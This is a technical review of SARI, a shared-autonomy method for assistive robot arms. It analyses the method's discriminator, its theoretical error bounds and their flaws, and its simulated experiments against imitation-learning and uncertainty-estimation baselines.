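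There is a further problem once the robot knows several tasks. The discriminator receives neither z nor a_R. It therefore measures whether the user's behaviour is familiar, which is not the same as whether the robot's response to it is correct. Suppose the arm is at a position that it has passed through on the way to both the cup and the fridge. The user pushes left at 10 cm/s, towards the cup. This is familiar, so β is 0.9. But if the earlier part of the motion looked more like the fridge, the encoder may still output a z for the fridge, and the policy will then output 10 cm/s to the right. The arm moves

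0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 cm/s

to the right, against the user. In CASA, by contrast, the robot share depends on how well the user's path fits the specific task that the robot is about to assist with.

SARI may recover from such an error by itself in two ways, but both take effort from the user. As the user keeps pushing left, the history that the encoder receives looks more like a reach for the cup. If the arm gets close to the fridge, a push to the left may also no longer resemble any recording made there, so β should fall. Giving the discriminator the whole history, or the robot's proposed action, might help it detect the mismatch earlier, but the network would be larger and need more training data.

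### Deformed copies as substitutes for new tasks

The discriminator learns to tell the user's recordings from distorted versions of them. Its training data includes no new tasks, so this method relies on the assumption that a real new task will look more like the distorted versions.

This assumption is most plausible for motions close to the old ones. If the simulated force moves the fridge path by 5 cm in various directions, the deformed copies surround the original. A network trained to separate the copies from the original may learn a boundary around the recordings and classify everything outside it as unfamiliar. Other tasks would then fall outside the boundary even if the designer had not anticipated them.

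However, the network isn't guaranteed to learn a closed boundary. Describing the position of a seven-joint arm takes seven numbers, and the command adds more, so a limited set of deformations covers only a few of the directions in which a new task could differ. If the user reaches for something 40 cm away from every path in the training data, neither the recordings nor their deformed copies constrain what the discriminator outputs there. The softmax function doesn't solve this because it turns the scores for "recorded" and "deformed" into shares that add up to 1 even if the behaviour resembles neither, a weakness it shares with Bayesian goal inference.

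The discriminator can also mistake a known task for a deformed copy, because ordinary differences between attempts change the start, end and shape of a recording, as the simulated force does. If the user begins with the arm slightly higher than usual, the discriminator may classify a seventh attempt at the fridge as unfamiliar, and the robot would then withhold help. Using a stronger force in training would make the robot more tolerant of such differences, but also more likely to mistake a nearby new task, such as one at the cupboard above the fridge, for the old one. Setting the threshold ε in CASA involves the same trade-off.

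Jonnavittula and colleagues derive an error bound for SARI that assumes an idealised discriminator, which computes how probable the user's command would be under the learned policy. A network trained on deformed copies may approximate this probability, but it is not directly trained to compute it.

### What SARI gives up by having no list

SARI puts every recording into the same dataset, so unlike CASA, it doesn't need cost functions or a decision about whether a task is new enough to add to a list. This helps someone who controls the arm all day and doesn't want to manage its training.

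A cost function that refers to an object is useful in practice because it still applies when the object moves. CASA can represent reaching a cup as reducing the distance to it, so the same cost function works once the robot locates the cup in its new position. SARI's policy, as implemented, learns motions through particular arm positions. If the cup moves to the other side of the table, the user has to steer the arm there again, and the robot has to learn the new motion from further repetitions.

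The list also lets CASA represent what it has inferred explicitly, with a separate κ for each task. An interface could show that the current motion fits "reach the cup" well and "pour" badly, or that it fits nothing on the list. A carer or technician could delete a task that the robot had learned badly. SARI has only a point z, a list of numbers without a name. To remove a badly learned way of opening the fridge, someone would have to find the relevant recordings, delete them and retrain the networks.

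During use, SARI also does not indicate that it has recognised the fridge or ask the user whether they are doing something new. When the arm starts drifting to the right, the user has to infer from the motion alone whether the software has wrongly taken the fridge, rather than the cup, as the goal, and then decide how hard to push back.

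## What theory guarantees when the user tries something new

If SARI mistakes a new task for an old one, its help pulls the arm away from the user's goal. Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how far from that goal the arm can end up. Their 2024 analysis has two theorems for motion along a line and two that extend them to any number of dimensions.

### One known goal and one new goal

Suppose a robot's hand can only move along a straight line and is at position s. The user has often steered it to a fridge handle at position g, but now wants a jar at position g*.

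The analysis assumes that the user's commands follow a normal distribution, or bell curve:

- in the recordings, a_H ~ N(g − s, σ_D²)
- in the current interaction, a_H ~ N(g* − s, σ_H²)

On average, the user aims straight at the goal and slows down as they get closer, commanding 30 cm/s from 30 cm away and 10 cm/s from 10 cm away. The spreads σ_D and σ_H measure how much the commands vary around this average. They can differ because one goal may be harder to steer to than the other.

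The analysis also assumes that SARI has learned perfectly. Its policy reproduces the old commands, so a_R ~ N(g − s, σ_D²), and its discriminator outputs the probability density of the user's current command under that policy:

β = 1/(√(2π)·σ_D) · exp(−(a_H − (g − s))² / (2σ_D²))

β is high when a command suits the fridge and low when it doesn't. The designer caps β at β_max.

### How to prove that an error stays small

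The error, e = g* − s, is the remaining distance to the new goal. Jonnavittula and colleagues track it with a Lyapunov function, V = ½e², which plays the same role as the energy of a ball in a bowl. The energy is lowest at the bottom, so if friction keeps reducing it, the ball must end up there.

A robot that pulls towards the fridge can stop V from falling all the way to zero. The proofs therefore show only that V falls on average whenever the error is larger than a certain limit. Engineers call such an error "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning that it eventually drops below the limit and stays there, and that the limit does not depend on when the motion starts. If the limit is 10 cm, the hand gets within 10 cm of the jar but may never get closer.

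The hand moves with the blended velocity a, so V changes at the rate −e·a. Averaging over the random commands gives

E[V̇] = −e·(E[(1 − β)·a_H] + E[β]·(g − s))

where V̇ is the rate of change of V and E[…] is an average. The rest of the derivation depends on whether the average robot share reaches the cap.

### When the robot share is at its cap

In the first theorem, the average density is at least β_max, so the analysis sets β to β_max throughout. This is the false positive that SARI is supposed to prevent, in which the robot treats the reach for the jar as another trip to the fridge. The average rate of change becomes

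E[V̇] = −e² + β_max·e·(g* − g)

The first term always reduces the error, and the second can increase it. The first is larger whenever

|g* − s| > β_max·|g* − g|

so the right-hand side is the limit on the error.

Suppose the jar is 50 cm beyond the fridge handle and β_max is 0.6, the cap in one of the controlled studies of SARI. When the hand is 20 cm past the handle, the user commands 30 cm/s towards the jar, and the robot's action is 20 cm/s back towards the handle. The weighted speeds are 0.4 × 30 = 12 cm/s forwards and 0.6 × 20 = 12 cm/s backwards. They cancel, so the arm stops 30 cm short of the jar, which equals the limit of 0.6 × 50 cm.

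A cap of 0.2 would reduce the limit to 10 cm, but the robot would also help less with the fridge. If the user let go of the joystick on the way to the handle, the arm would move at 20% of the speed the policy outputs, compared with 60% under a cap of 0.6. Jonnavittula and colleagues describe the choice of this cap, β_max, as a trade-off between error and human effort.

With β_max = 1, the bound is the whole distance between the goals. The arm could then take the user to the fridge and stay there without exceeding the bound, so the theorem does not rule out the failure that motivated the analysis.

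### When the robot share stays below its cap

The second theorem covers a robot that at least partly detects the difference. The average robot share is then

E[β] = 1/√(2π(σ_D² + σ_H²)) · exp(−(g* − g)² / (2(σ_D² + σ_H²)))

and it falls quickly as the goals move apart.

The derivation also needs the average of β·a_H. The two factors are not independent, because β is highest when the user's command happens to suit the fridge. Multiplying the two bell curves and integrating gives

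E[β·a_H] = E[β]·(σ_H²·(g − s) + σ_D²·(g* − s)) / (σ_D² + σ_H²)

After substitution, V falls on average whenever

|g* − s| > E[β] · σ_D²/(σ_D² + σ_H²) · |g* − g|

The fraction in the middle is always below 1, so this limit is lower than one based on the average share alone. The robot takes the most control when the user's command already resembles a command for the fridge, so replacing it with the robot's own makes less difference.

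### The worst new goal is close to an old one

If both spreads are 1 and distances are in metres, the second theorem gives these limits:

| Distance between the goals (m) | Average robot share | Limit on the error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

When the goals are very close, the robot often intervenes but cannot pull the hand far off course, and it hardly intervenes when they are far apart. The limit is highest at an intermediate distance of √(σ_D² + σ_H²), which is 1.41 m here. The worst case is therefore closer to the old goal for people whose commands vary less.

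The effect of the spreads is less simple. Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that consistent past commands and noisy present commands both reduce the error, because each makes the new commands easier to tell from the old ones. The formula gives the same result for goals 1 m apart. Reducing σ_D from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.11 to 0.05 m, and raising σ_H from 1 to 2 lowers it to 0.03 m.

But more noise in the user's current commands can also raise the limit. If the goals are 3 m apart and σ_D is 1, raising σ_H from 0.5 to 1 increases the limit from 0.02 to 0.04 m. This happens because noisy commands towards a distant goal sometimes resemble the old ones, which precise commands almost never do. According to the formula, more noise raises the limit whenever the distance between the goals exceeds √3 times √(σ_D² + σ_H²).

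### Nearby goals also defeat robots with a list

Jonnavittula and colleagues relate their worst case to a result in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020). Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for situations where hindsight optimisation fails. Their software varied the positions of two bottles on a table and a simulated user's path, then kept the worst result for each combination of bottle spacing and user noise. Each search ran 10,000 scenarios of up to ten seconds.

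The robot failed when the bottles were close together and the commands were noisy. It also failed even with a nearly perfect user if one bottle stood close behind the other, because the hand reached the near bottle on its way to the far one and stopped there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced these failures to two causes. The robot's cost function dropped near each object, which made the nearer bottle seem a much more likely goal than the other. The simulated user's commands also became weaker as the hand approached the next point on the path, so the robot's own motion could cancel them. Removing the drop in cost fixed the failures in both examples they examined. Having the user push as hard as possible also fixed them, although a real person would then have to push against the robot's motion.

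In these failures, both bottles were on the robot's list and it chose the wrong one, whereas SARI's theorems concern a goal that the robot has never recorded. Noise made the right bottle harder for the robot with a list to identify, while in SARI's analysis it can make the robot withdraw. In both results, commands for nearby goals look alike.

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) found that the same method can fail even when the goals on the robot's list are far apart and the simulated user is nearly optimal. They made the search for failures more efficient by using neural networks to predict which scenarios would go badly. They note that such failures are so rare that a study in which people used the robot freely would need a very large number of participants to observe them.

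### What guarantees for listed goals require

When goals are too close together for the robot to distinguish easily, one remedy is to move the objects. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which the robot identifies the right goal with a chosen probability. For each wrong goal, they calculate a margin, the logarithm of how many times more probable the right goal is. Joystick noise makes this margin vary, and they approximate the variation with a normal distribution.

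With two goals, the robot picks the right one at least 95% of the time if the average margin is more than about 1.64 standard deviations above zero. With five goals, the 5% allowance for errors is split among four wrong answers, so each margin must be about 2.24 standard deviations above zero. The software searches for an arrangement of objects that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible, which might mean separating tea bags that a person would keep side by side.

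This guarantee applies only to a known, finite list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a newer system that also needs the true goal to be among its candidates.

An earlier stability proof shows what happens to the mathematics when the goal is missing. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, used the same Lyapunov function for a robot that divides its help among listed goals according to their probabilities. When the person and the robot have equal weight, the error is certain to shrink if

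P(g*)·‖e‖ > σ_h + (1 − P(g*))·σ_r

Here P(g*) is the probability the robot assigns to the true goal, σ_h is the largest command the person can give, and σ_r is the distance to the furthest wrong goal. The condition becomes easier to meet as P(g*) rises. But for a goal that isn't on the list, P(g*) is 0, so the left-hand side is 0 and the condition never holds.

SARI's theorems are based on comparing the user's commands with earlier ones and do not require this probability, so they can provide a limit for a goal that is not in the software.

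### From a line to a robot arm

A real hand can deviate in several directions. For d dimensions, the spreads become covariance matrices, Σ_D and Σ_H, which record how much the commands vary in each direction and whether variations in different directions go together. The third theorem gives the same limit as the first, β_max·‖g* − g‖, where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. The fourth gives

λ·E[β]·‖g* − g‖

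where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (Σ_D + Σ_H)⁻¹Σ_D. It replaces the fraction in the one-dimensional limit, and if the noise is the same in every direction, the two are equal. The average robot share is now

E[β] = 1/√((2π)^d · det(Σ_D + Σ_H)) · exp(−½(g* − g)ᵀ(Σ_D + Σ_H)⁻¹(g* − g))

The proof of the fourth theorem has a gap. It assumes that multiplying a vector by the matrix (Σ_D + Σ_H)⁻¹Σ_D lengthens it by a factor of at most λ. This is true if the matrix is symmetric, but it is symmetric only if Σ_D and Σ_H commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. They might not commute if a user's old commands varied mostly from left to right and the new ones vary along a diagonal. Using the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, instead of λ would close the gap, but the limit would sometimes be higher.

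### Comparing the limits with simulated users

Jonnavittula and colleagues checked whether a trained version of SARI behaves like the perfect one in the proofs. They trained SARI on 250 one-dimensional demonstrations of a simulated user reaching for the old goal. The simulated user then reached for a series of new goals, with 10,000 runs for each.

When both spreads were 1 m, the second theorem applied at every distance, and the measured error closely matched its limit. When both were 0.1 m, the first theorem applied to nearby goals, and the measured error was consistently below that theorem's limit. For goals farther away, the second theorem applied, and the measured error again closely matched its limit.

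One likely reason for the lower errors is that the first theorem always keeps the robot's share of control at its cap. For goals 10 cm apart, with spreads of 0.1 m and β_max = 1, the average density is about 2.2, well above the cap, but roughly a quarter of the individual commands have a density below 1. For those commands, a robot that followed the formula would return some control to the user.

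The second test used a Franka Emika arm, again with a simulated user. SARI learned from 25 demonstrations, and the team ran five trials for each new goal. The commands varied by 1 cm along each of three axes, so the two covariance matrices commuted and the gap in the proof did not affect this test. As in one dimension, the results closely matched the fourth theorem, and the errors stayed below the third theorem's limit.

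These tests support the assumption that the networks can learn what the proofs require, at least from one old goal and plenty of data. They do not test the assumptions about people, because the simulated users drew their commands from the same bell curves that the proofs assume. With a few recordings of several tasks, as in the 2021 study with people, the policy would no longer consist of commands towards a single goal g, which is the only case the theorems cover.

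### A robot share that depends on the units

The assumption about the discriminator has a more basic problem. The robot share β is a fraction of control, so it should not depend on whether the designer measures distances in metres or centimetres. A probability density does depend on the unit, because the area under its curve must equal 1. A curve that becomes 100 times as wide when metres are converted to centimetres must also become one-hundredth as high.

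Suppose both spreads are 0.1 m, the goals are 0.2 m apart, and the cap β_max is 1. In metres, the formula gives an average share of 1.04. This exceeds the cap, so the first theorem applies and the limit is 20 cm. In centimetres, the spreads are 10 and the distance is 20, so the average share is 0.0104. The second theorem then applies, and the limit is 0.0104 × 0.5 × 20, or about 0.10 cm. Changing only the unit makes one limit nearly 200 times as large as the other.

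The discrepancy grows with the number of dimensions. With the spreads from the Franka arm test and a cap of 1, the third theorem applies until the goals are about 6.3 cm apart if the designer works in metres. If the designer works in centimetres, the third theorem never applies, and the fourth theorem limits the error to less than 0.1 mm for every possible goal.

Some of the reassuring limits in the table above have the same cause. They are low partly because the robot gives little help with any task. When σ_D is 1, the density cannot exceed 0.40, so a robot that used the density as its share of control would never take more than 40%, even on a task it had recorded 250 times.

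Le Lan and Dinh (2020) explain in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* why this problem extends beyond one formula. A change of coordinates that stretches or compresses the space changes the densities, even though the events are the same. A suitable change can give every point the same density, so that nothing looks unusual. They conclude that anyone who uses low density to detect unfamiliar cases is making an assumption about the coordinates and should state it.

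For the choice of units, there is a simple repair. Dividing the density by its highest value gives

β = exp(−(a_H − (g − s))² / (2σ_D²))

This is always between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the command is exactly what the policy expects. With no lower cap, the rest of the derivation still works. For spreads of 10 cm and goals 20 cm apart, the limit is 2.6 cm whichever unit is used. The worst distance is still √(σ_D² + σ_H²), or 14 cm, where the limit is 3.0 cm. The share would still depend on other choices after the repair, such as whether to describe the motion by hand position or joint angles.

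SARI does not have this defect in the same form, because it uses a softmax output instead of a density. But the proofs assume a robot that uses the density, so their numerical limits do not apply to SARI. The qualitative result, that the hardest new goals are fairly close to old ones, depends less on the exact formula.

### How real users differ from the model

The theorems limit the average error, so a single attempt can go worse. Suppose a user steers without help, the user's commands have a spread of 1 m/s, and the software reads a new command every 0.1 seconds. The limit on the average error is zero because the robot isn't interfering. Yet if the noise in each command is independent, the hand keeps wandering around the jar with a standard deviation of about 23 cm. To grasp the jar, the user needs the hand to be steady as well as correct on average.

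The model also makes new goals unusually easy to detect because it assumes that the user's average commanded speed is proportional to the distance to the goal. Suppose the fridge handle is 40 cm ahead and the jar is 60 cm ahead in the same direction. The user's first command would then average 40 cm/s for the handle and 60 cm/s for the jar. This 20 cm/s difference stays the same wherever the hand is, so the average robot share is constant from start to finish.

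A person with a joystick limited to 10 cm/s would probably push it all the way forward for both. The commands would then be identical until the hand neared the handle, as with the cupboard above the fridge. The conflict would come at the handle, where the recorded commands slow down but the user keeps pushing forward. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that hindsight optimisation got stuck in this same arrangement, with one object behind the other.

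## Simulated users and the comparison with imitation learning

The theorems cover a robot that has learned a single goal perfectly. Jonnavittula and Losey tested SARI with simulated users in 2021 to see how the trained networks perform on several tasks, and Jonnavittula and colleagues added tests with more tasks in the longer paper. A simulated user is a program that computes a good command at each step and adds random noise to it. It can repeat a task hundreds of times and give every method the same kind of input, but it doesn't learn to rely on the robot's help the way a person might. Most of these tests used a real robot arm.

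### Testing the encoder

Jonnavittula and Losey built a simpler robot, which they called DAgger, to find out whether SARI's encoder helps. DAgger has no encoder and feeds the whole interaction so far directly into the policy.

A simulated user taught a Franka Emika arm to reach for a can of soup, a notepad and a tape measure, with three or five demonstrations per object. Both methods trained on the same recordings. In the test, the user steered for only the first 0.5 seconds. The robot then had to work out which object the user wanted and finish the reach alone.

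The hand ended up closer to the right object with SARI, a statistically significant difference (t(29) = 3.215, p < 0.05). The 29 degrees of freedom mean that the test compared 30 pairs of results, which matches three objects, two amounts of data and five trials. The average difference was therefore about 0.59 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, SARI would have been more accurate in about 72% of pairs. The evidence may be weaker than 30 independent pairs would provide, since reaches for different objects in the same trial probably used the same trained networks.

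SARI and the simpler robot both start from the arm's state and the interaction so far, and a large enough single network could learn to do the work of both the encoder and the policy. So if the encoder helps, it does so by making the tasks easier to learn from a few recordings. Network size could also explain part of the result. In the best version of SARI, the encoder and policy had nine hidden layers in total, and Jonnavittula and colleagues say only that the baselines used similar networks. A baseline with the same number of parameters as SARI would show how much of the advantage comes from the encoder.

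### A baseline without DAgger's corrections

The "DAgger" robot in this test learned only from demonstrations that the user had given beforehand. Jonnavittula and Losey describe its training as behaviour cloning. It left out the step that gives DAgger its name, in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts and the developer adds the corrections to the training data.

The missing corrections matter in this test because the robot moves alone after the first half-second, so small errors can build up. The result shows that an encoder improved behaviour cloning on three goals, but not that SARI would beat DAgger after a few rounds of correction.

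SARI had no such corrections either, so the comparison was even in that respect. DAgger's theory couldn't have predicted which method would win with so little data. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that DAgger's improved error bounds depend on how well the learner can do in the situations it visits and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

In daily use, the simpler policy could learn from the user's corrections just as SARI does, so a test over several rounds of use and retraining would be more informative than one on a fixed set of demonstrations.

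### How a policy can estimate its own uncertainty

SARI uses a separate discriminator to decide when to return control. An alternative is to estimate the policy's own uncertainty. A neural network normally outputs one action with no indication of how reliable it is, but some methods get several actions from it and measure how much they differ.

One way to recognise unfamiliar situations is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) also uses dropout while the robot is running. For each situation, the software runs the network several times with different units switched off. If the situation resembles the training data, the outputs should be close together. Four runs might give 9, 10, 10 and 11 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In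 an unfamiliar situation, they might give 2, 14, −5 and 9 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

The other way is to train an ensemble, a set of separate networks that learn the same task. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used the variance between the networks' actions as a measure of doubt. All the networks are trained to fit the recorded actions, so they agree near the recordings but can disagree elsewhere. In a test with ten networks that learned to balance a pendulum, low-variance situations clustered around those for which the expert had supplied actions.

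Both original methods also compare the robot's proposal with the expert's action. DropoutDAgger lets the robot act only if enough of the sampled actions, 60% in one experiment, fall within a set distance of the expert's action. EnsembleDAgger requires the average action to be close to the expert's and the variance to be low.

Jonnavittula and colleagues left out the original rule's comparison between the robot's action and the user's. They used a dropout probability of 0.1 and ensembles of 20 networks, and obtained β by scaling the variance with a constant, which they tuned on a task the robot had learned. If all 20 networks output 10 cm/s to the right while the user pushes left at 10 cm/s, the variance is zero, so a rule based on variance alone gives the robot a large share of control. The original rule would return control to the user because the two actions differ by 20 cm/s. The comparison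 would need no extra input in shared autonomy, where the user's command is always available.

They kept the variance limit, the more useful half of the rule. On a simulated running robot, Menda and colleagues found that the variance limit alone worked better than the comparison with the expert alone, because an untrained policy sometimes agrees with the expert by chance. But adding the comparison to the variance limit always improved the joint performance of robot and expert.

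### Returning control too readily

Jonnavittula and Losey compared dropout with SARI's discriminator by having a simulated user reach for a glass and lift it. Each robot had five recordings of the task and shared control with the user throughout the test. Since the task was known, β should have stayed high. The dropout robot returned control after minor deviations from the recordings, even when it could still have helped, while SARI's confidence remained high. The researchers plotted the average β over five trials but did not report a significance test.

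The difference probably arises because SARI's discriminator learns from the deformed copies how much variation to accept, while the dropout policy is not trained to recognize harmless variations. The policy's variance measures how much its action changes when a random tenth of the units is dropped, and this can be large even on a known task if the network is small and has learned from little data. The glass task also has abrupt changes, such as the switch from reaching to lifting. Two runs of the network might switch at slightly different moments and so output different actions, although either would be acceptable.

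Menda and colleagues also designed DropoutDAgger for a different purpose, which was to train an autonomous robot safely. When their robot returned control unnecessarily, it only took up some of the expert's time, but an assistive robot that does this leaves a person who wants help lifting a glass without that help. They found that stricter settings made their robot return control more often, until it learned no better than with behaviour cloning. The dropout robot's behaviour with the glass may therefore depend partly on the constant that converts variance into β.

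A bigger gap in the test is that it used only a known task, so a robot that always took full control would have had a perfect score. As with CASA's threshold, a setting that makes fewer errors on known tasks usually makes more on unseen ones. Suppose one setting wrongly returns control in 30 of 100 attempts at known tasks and wrongly keeps it in 5 of 100 attempts at unseen tasks, while another wrongly returns it in 5 and wrongly keeps it in 30. The second setting would score better on the glass test, but a user who often tries new things might be better off with the first. The sensitivity that was a weakness with the glass could be an advantage on an unseen task, but neither paper tests dropout on one.

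### Noisy users and an unseen cup

Jonnavittula and colleagues tested SARI itself on an unseen task, with increasingly noisy simulated users. They trained it on five recordings of opening a drawer. A simulated user then alternated between opening the drawer and reaching for a cup, a task the robot had no recordings of (the 2021 paper mostly calls the cup a can). The simulated user took ideal commands and added random noise of equal strength in every direction. For comparison, it also did both tasks by direct teleoperation.

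The team ran the test five times and measured human effort, the time the user spends steering divided by the average time the task takes. SARI reduced the effort of opening the drawer at every noise level. Reaching for the cup took no more effort with SARI than with direct teleoperation, and often took less. The researchers explain that the two tasks started similarly, so the robot could automate the beginning of the reach.

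This is a good result for the user, but the robot did not return full control at the start of an unseen task. Its guess did no harm because the drawer and the cup required the same motion at first. Based on the theory, a harder test would use an unseen goal fairly close to a recorded one, with paths that separate late. Human effort might also understate the harm in such a test. If the robot pulls the wrong way for part of the task, the user may steer for the same fraction of a longer task, so a study should also measure how long the task takes and how often the robot opposes the user.

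The noise was also easier to handle than some real users' errors, because independent errors largely cancel out over time. If each command is off by 5 cm/s in a random direction along one axis, the average error over 100 commands is typically about 0.5 cm/s. Errors don't cancel this way when a user's hand always drifts to the left, and someone with spasms may produce several bad commands in a row. SARI had also trained on this type of noise, which the team had added to copies of its training data. The result shows that SARI tolerates this kind of imprecision, but it is weak evidence about people with motor impairments.

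### Learning more goals and skills

A robot in daily use has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Jonnavittula and colleagues tested this ability in a comparison with an ensemble, first with goals and then with skills.

For the goals, the researchers simulated both the Franka arm and the user. The user repeatedly reached for one randomly placed goal, then for two, and so on up to 20. At each stage, the researchers tested the robot on every goal so far and measured how far its hand ended up from the intended goal. This distance stayed roughly constant for both methods as the number of goals grew, and it was always smaller with SARI.

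Each method made 100 reaches per goal at each stage, but only SARI's results include the variation from one training run to the next. The team trained SARI 20 times and had each version reach for the goal five times. The ensemble's 20 networks had to act together as one robot, which made all 100 reaches. The ensemble's results show how much its error varies with the user's noise, but a second ensemble might have done somewhat better or worse.

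In the skill tests, a simulated user steered a real Universal Robots UR10 arm through up to eight kitchen tasks, including opening a drawer, stabbing a piece of fruit and pushing a bowl. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the best possible score and the robot's actual score. They ran the sequence forward and in reverse so that the hardest skills coming last could not alone explain a rise in regret. Regret rose for both methods as the number of skills increased, but SARI's remained lower.

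Jonnavittula and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Skills are more complicated than straight reaches, and the arm passes through similar positions during different skills, which makes the skills harder to tell apart.

This kind of overlap is a particular problem for an ensemble. Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert usually has one best action in each situation, which is less likely when the robot has learned several tasks. Suppose the recordings at some position contain equal numbers of commands of 10 cm/s to the left and to the right, and the history doesn't yet show which the user wants. If ten networks output the left command and ten output the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm/s and the robot returns control. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) describes this as a flaw, because the ensemble method treats a choice between valid actions as a lack of knowledge.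 An autonomous robot could take either action, but an assistive robot has to wait for the user's choice, so returning control here is correct.

The opposite case, in which the networks agree on a wrong action, is more dangerous for an assistive robot. Training by squared error can lead every network to output the average action, which is 0. The variance between the networks is then also 0, which suggests high confidence, and the robot holds the arm still while the user tries to move it.

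Neither experiment shows what would happen if the robot could no longer train on all its recordings. A network that trains only on recent data often loses its earlier skills. Even with all the data available, the robot's help got worse by the eighth skill, and a person could easily need more than eight in a kitchen.

### What counts as a new task

According to the 2021 paper's abstract, SARI robots "outperform imitation learning baselines on new tasks". Whether the experiments support this depends on what "new" means.

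| Simulated test | Recordings of the task | Compared with | Result for SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching one of three goals | 3 or 5 per goal | Behaviour cloning, labelled DAgger | Lower final error |
| Lifting a glass | 5 | Dropout | Kept control when it should |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | Direct teleoperation | Less effort |
| Reaching for a cup | None | Direct teleoperation | No more effort, often less |
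| Up to 20 goals | Repeated reaches | Ensemble | Lower error |
| Up to 8 skills | Repeated attempts | Ensemble | Lower regret |

Every comparison with imitation learning used unlisted tasks that the robot had already recorded several times. The only unseen task was the cup, and that experiment compared SARI with a user working without assistance. The claim is therefore reasonable for unlisted tasks, but these experiments do not support it for unseen ones.

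The evidence for the claim also comes entirely from simulated users. In their 2021 study with people, Jonnavittula and Losey compared SARI with existing shared autonomy and direct teleoperation, but not with the imitation baselines.

SARI is itself a form of imitation learning, with an encoder and a discriminator added, so treating the two as rivals would also be misleading. Jonnavittula and Losey call their simulations an ablation study, a test of what each part of a system contributes. That term describes the experiments better than the abstract does. The simulations are evidence that the encoder and discriminator improve imitation learning from a handful of recordings.

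### Later methods for asking a human

Dropout and ensembles are still in use. *VR-DAgger* (2026) describes a system that applies dropout while a robot hand works by itself in simulation. The system picks out the stretches where the policy was most uncertain, and a person in a virtual-reality headset corrects them. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, including both the variance limit and the comparison with the expert's action.

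Many robots now use a diffusion policy, which starts from random actions and refines them step by step into a plausible one. It can represent moving left and moving right as separate options instead of averaging them. However, it has no built-in way to detect an unfamiliar situation. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) notes that such policies generally depend on demonstrations that cover enough situations. Lee and colleagues derive a measure of uncertainty from the diffusion policy's existing training objective. On stacking, pushing and plugging tasks, they report a 39.0% improvement in predicting failures and a 20.6% improvement in task completion.

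A robot may also need help in a familiar position, such as when its arm is holding a full glass near the edge of a table. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests an intervention either when its ensemble disagrees or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. SARI's discriminator does not estimate this chance.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared an ensemble's uncertainty with the moments when a human supervisor chose to intervene in simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned, the supervisor took over, but the uncertainty measure gave no warning. On a curve the program could already handle, the measure triggered a request for help that the supervisor considered unnecessary.

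Cai and colleagues' alternative learns from disagreements between the human and the robot. For each recorded situation, the software gives the human's action a score of −1. The robot's action gets +1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a threshold. A network learns to predict these scores, and the robot asks for help when the predicted score of its own action is high. As the robot comes to act like the human, fewer situations get a score of +1, so it asks less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency, although they tested the method only in simulated driving and grid worlds.

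This idea suits an assistive arm. SARI's discriminator doesn't take the robot's proposed action into account. A network that scores this action could learn to recognise when the policy responds to a familiar command with the wrong task, and the user's recorded commands already contain the data it would need.

Another option is to let the person decide when to take over. In *RoboCopilot* (2025), the operator watches the robot, takes control when it makes a mistake and hands control back afterwards. This method doesn't need a detector, but the operator has to pay attention all the time. A person steering an assistive arm usually pays attention anyway, though they may watch less closely as the robot gets better.

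### Calibrating when to return control

All of these detectors need a threshold, and researchers now aim to choose it with a statistical guarantee, usually through conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from examples with known answers. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this method to two warning signs, one based on the robot's observations and the other on the entropy of its predicted actions.

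*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses it to choose between different kinds of help. The robot receives a text instruction worded like speech, generates several possible motions and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, then assigns a probability to each motion and to the option "none of the above".

Suppose the designer has 99 example runs and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each run, the software subtracts from 1 the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If this is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 in later use. When only one motion remains, the robot carries it out. When several options remain, it asks the user a question. When only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take over and learns from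 the correction.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, and an unseen task at home may not. The system also needs an instruction in words, whereas SARI has to infer the task from the user's joystick input.

The same calculation could set a threshold for SARI's discriminator, but it would require more recordings than the studies used. To guarantee that the robot wrongly returns control in at most 10% of attempts at a known task, the designer needs at least nine recordings that the networks were not trained on. With five, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is one in six. The guarantee would not limit how often the robot keeps control on an unseen task, because that rate can't be estimated from known tasks alone.

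### What a fair comparison would now include

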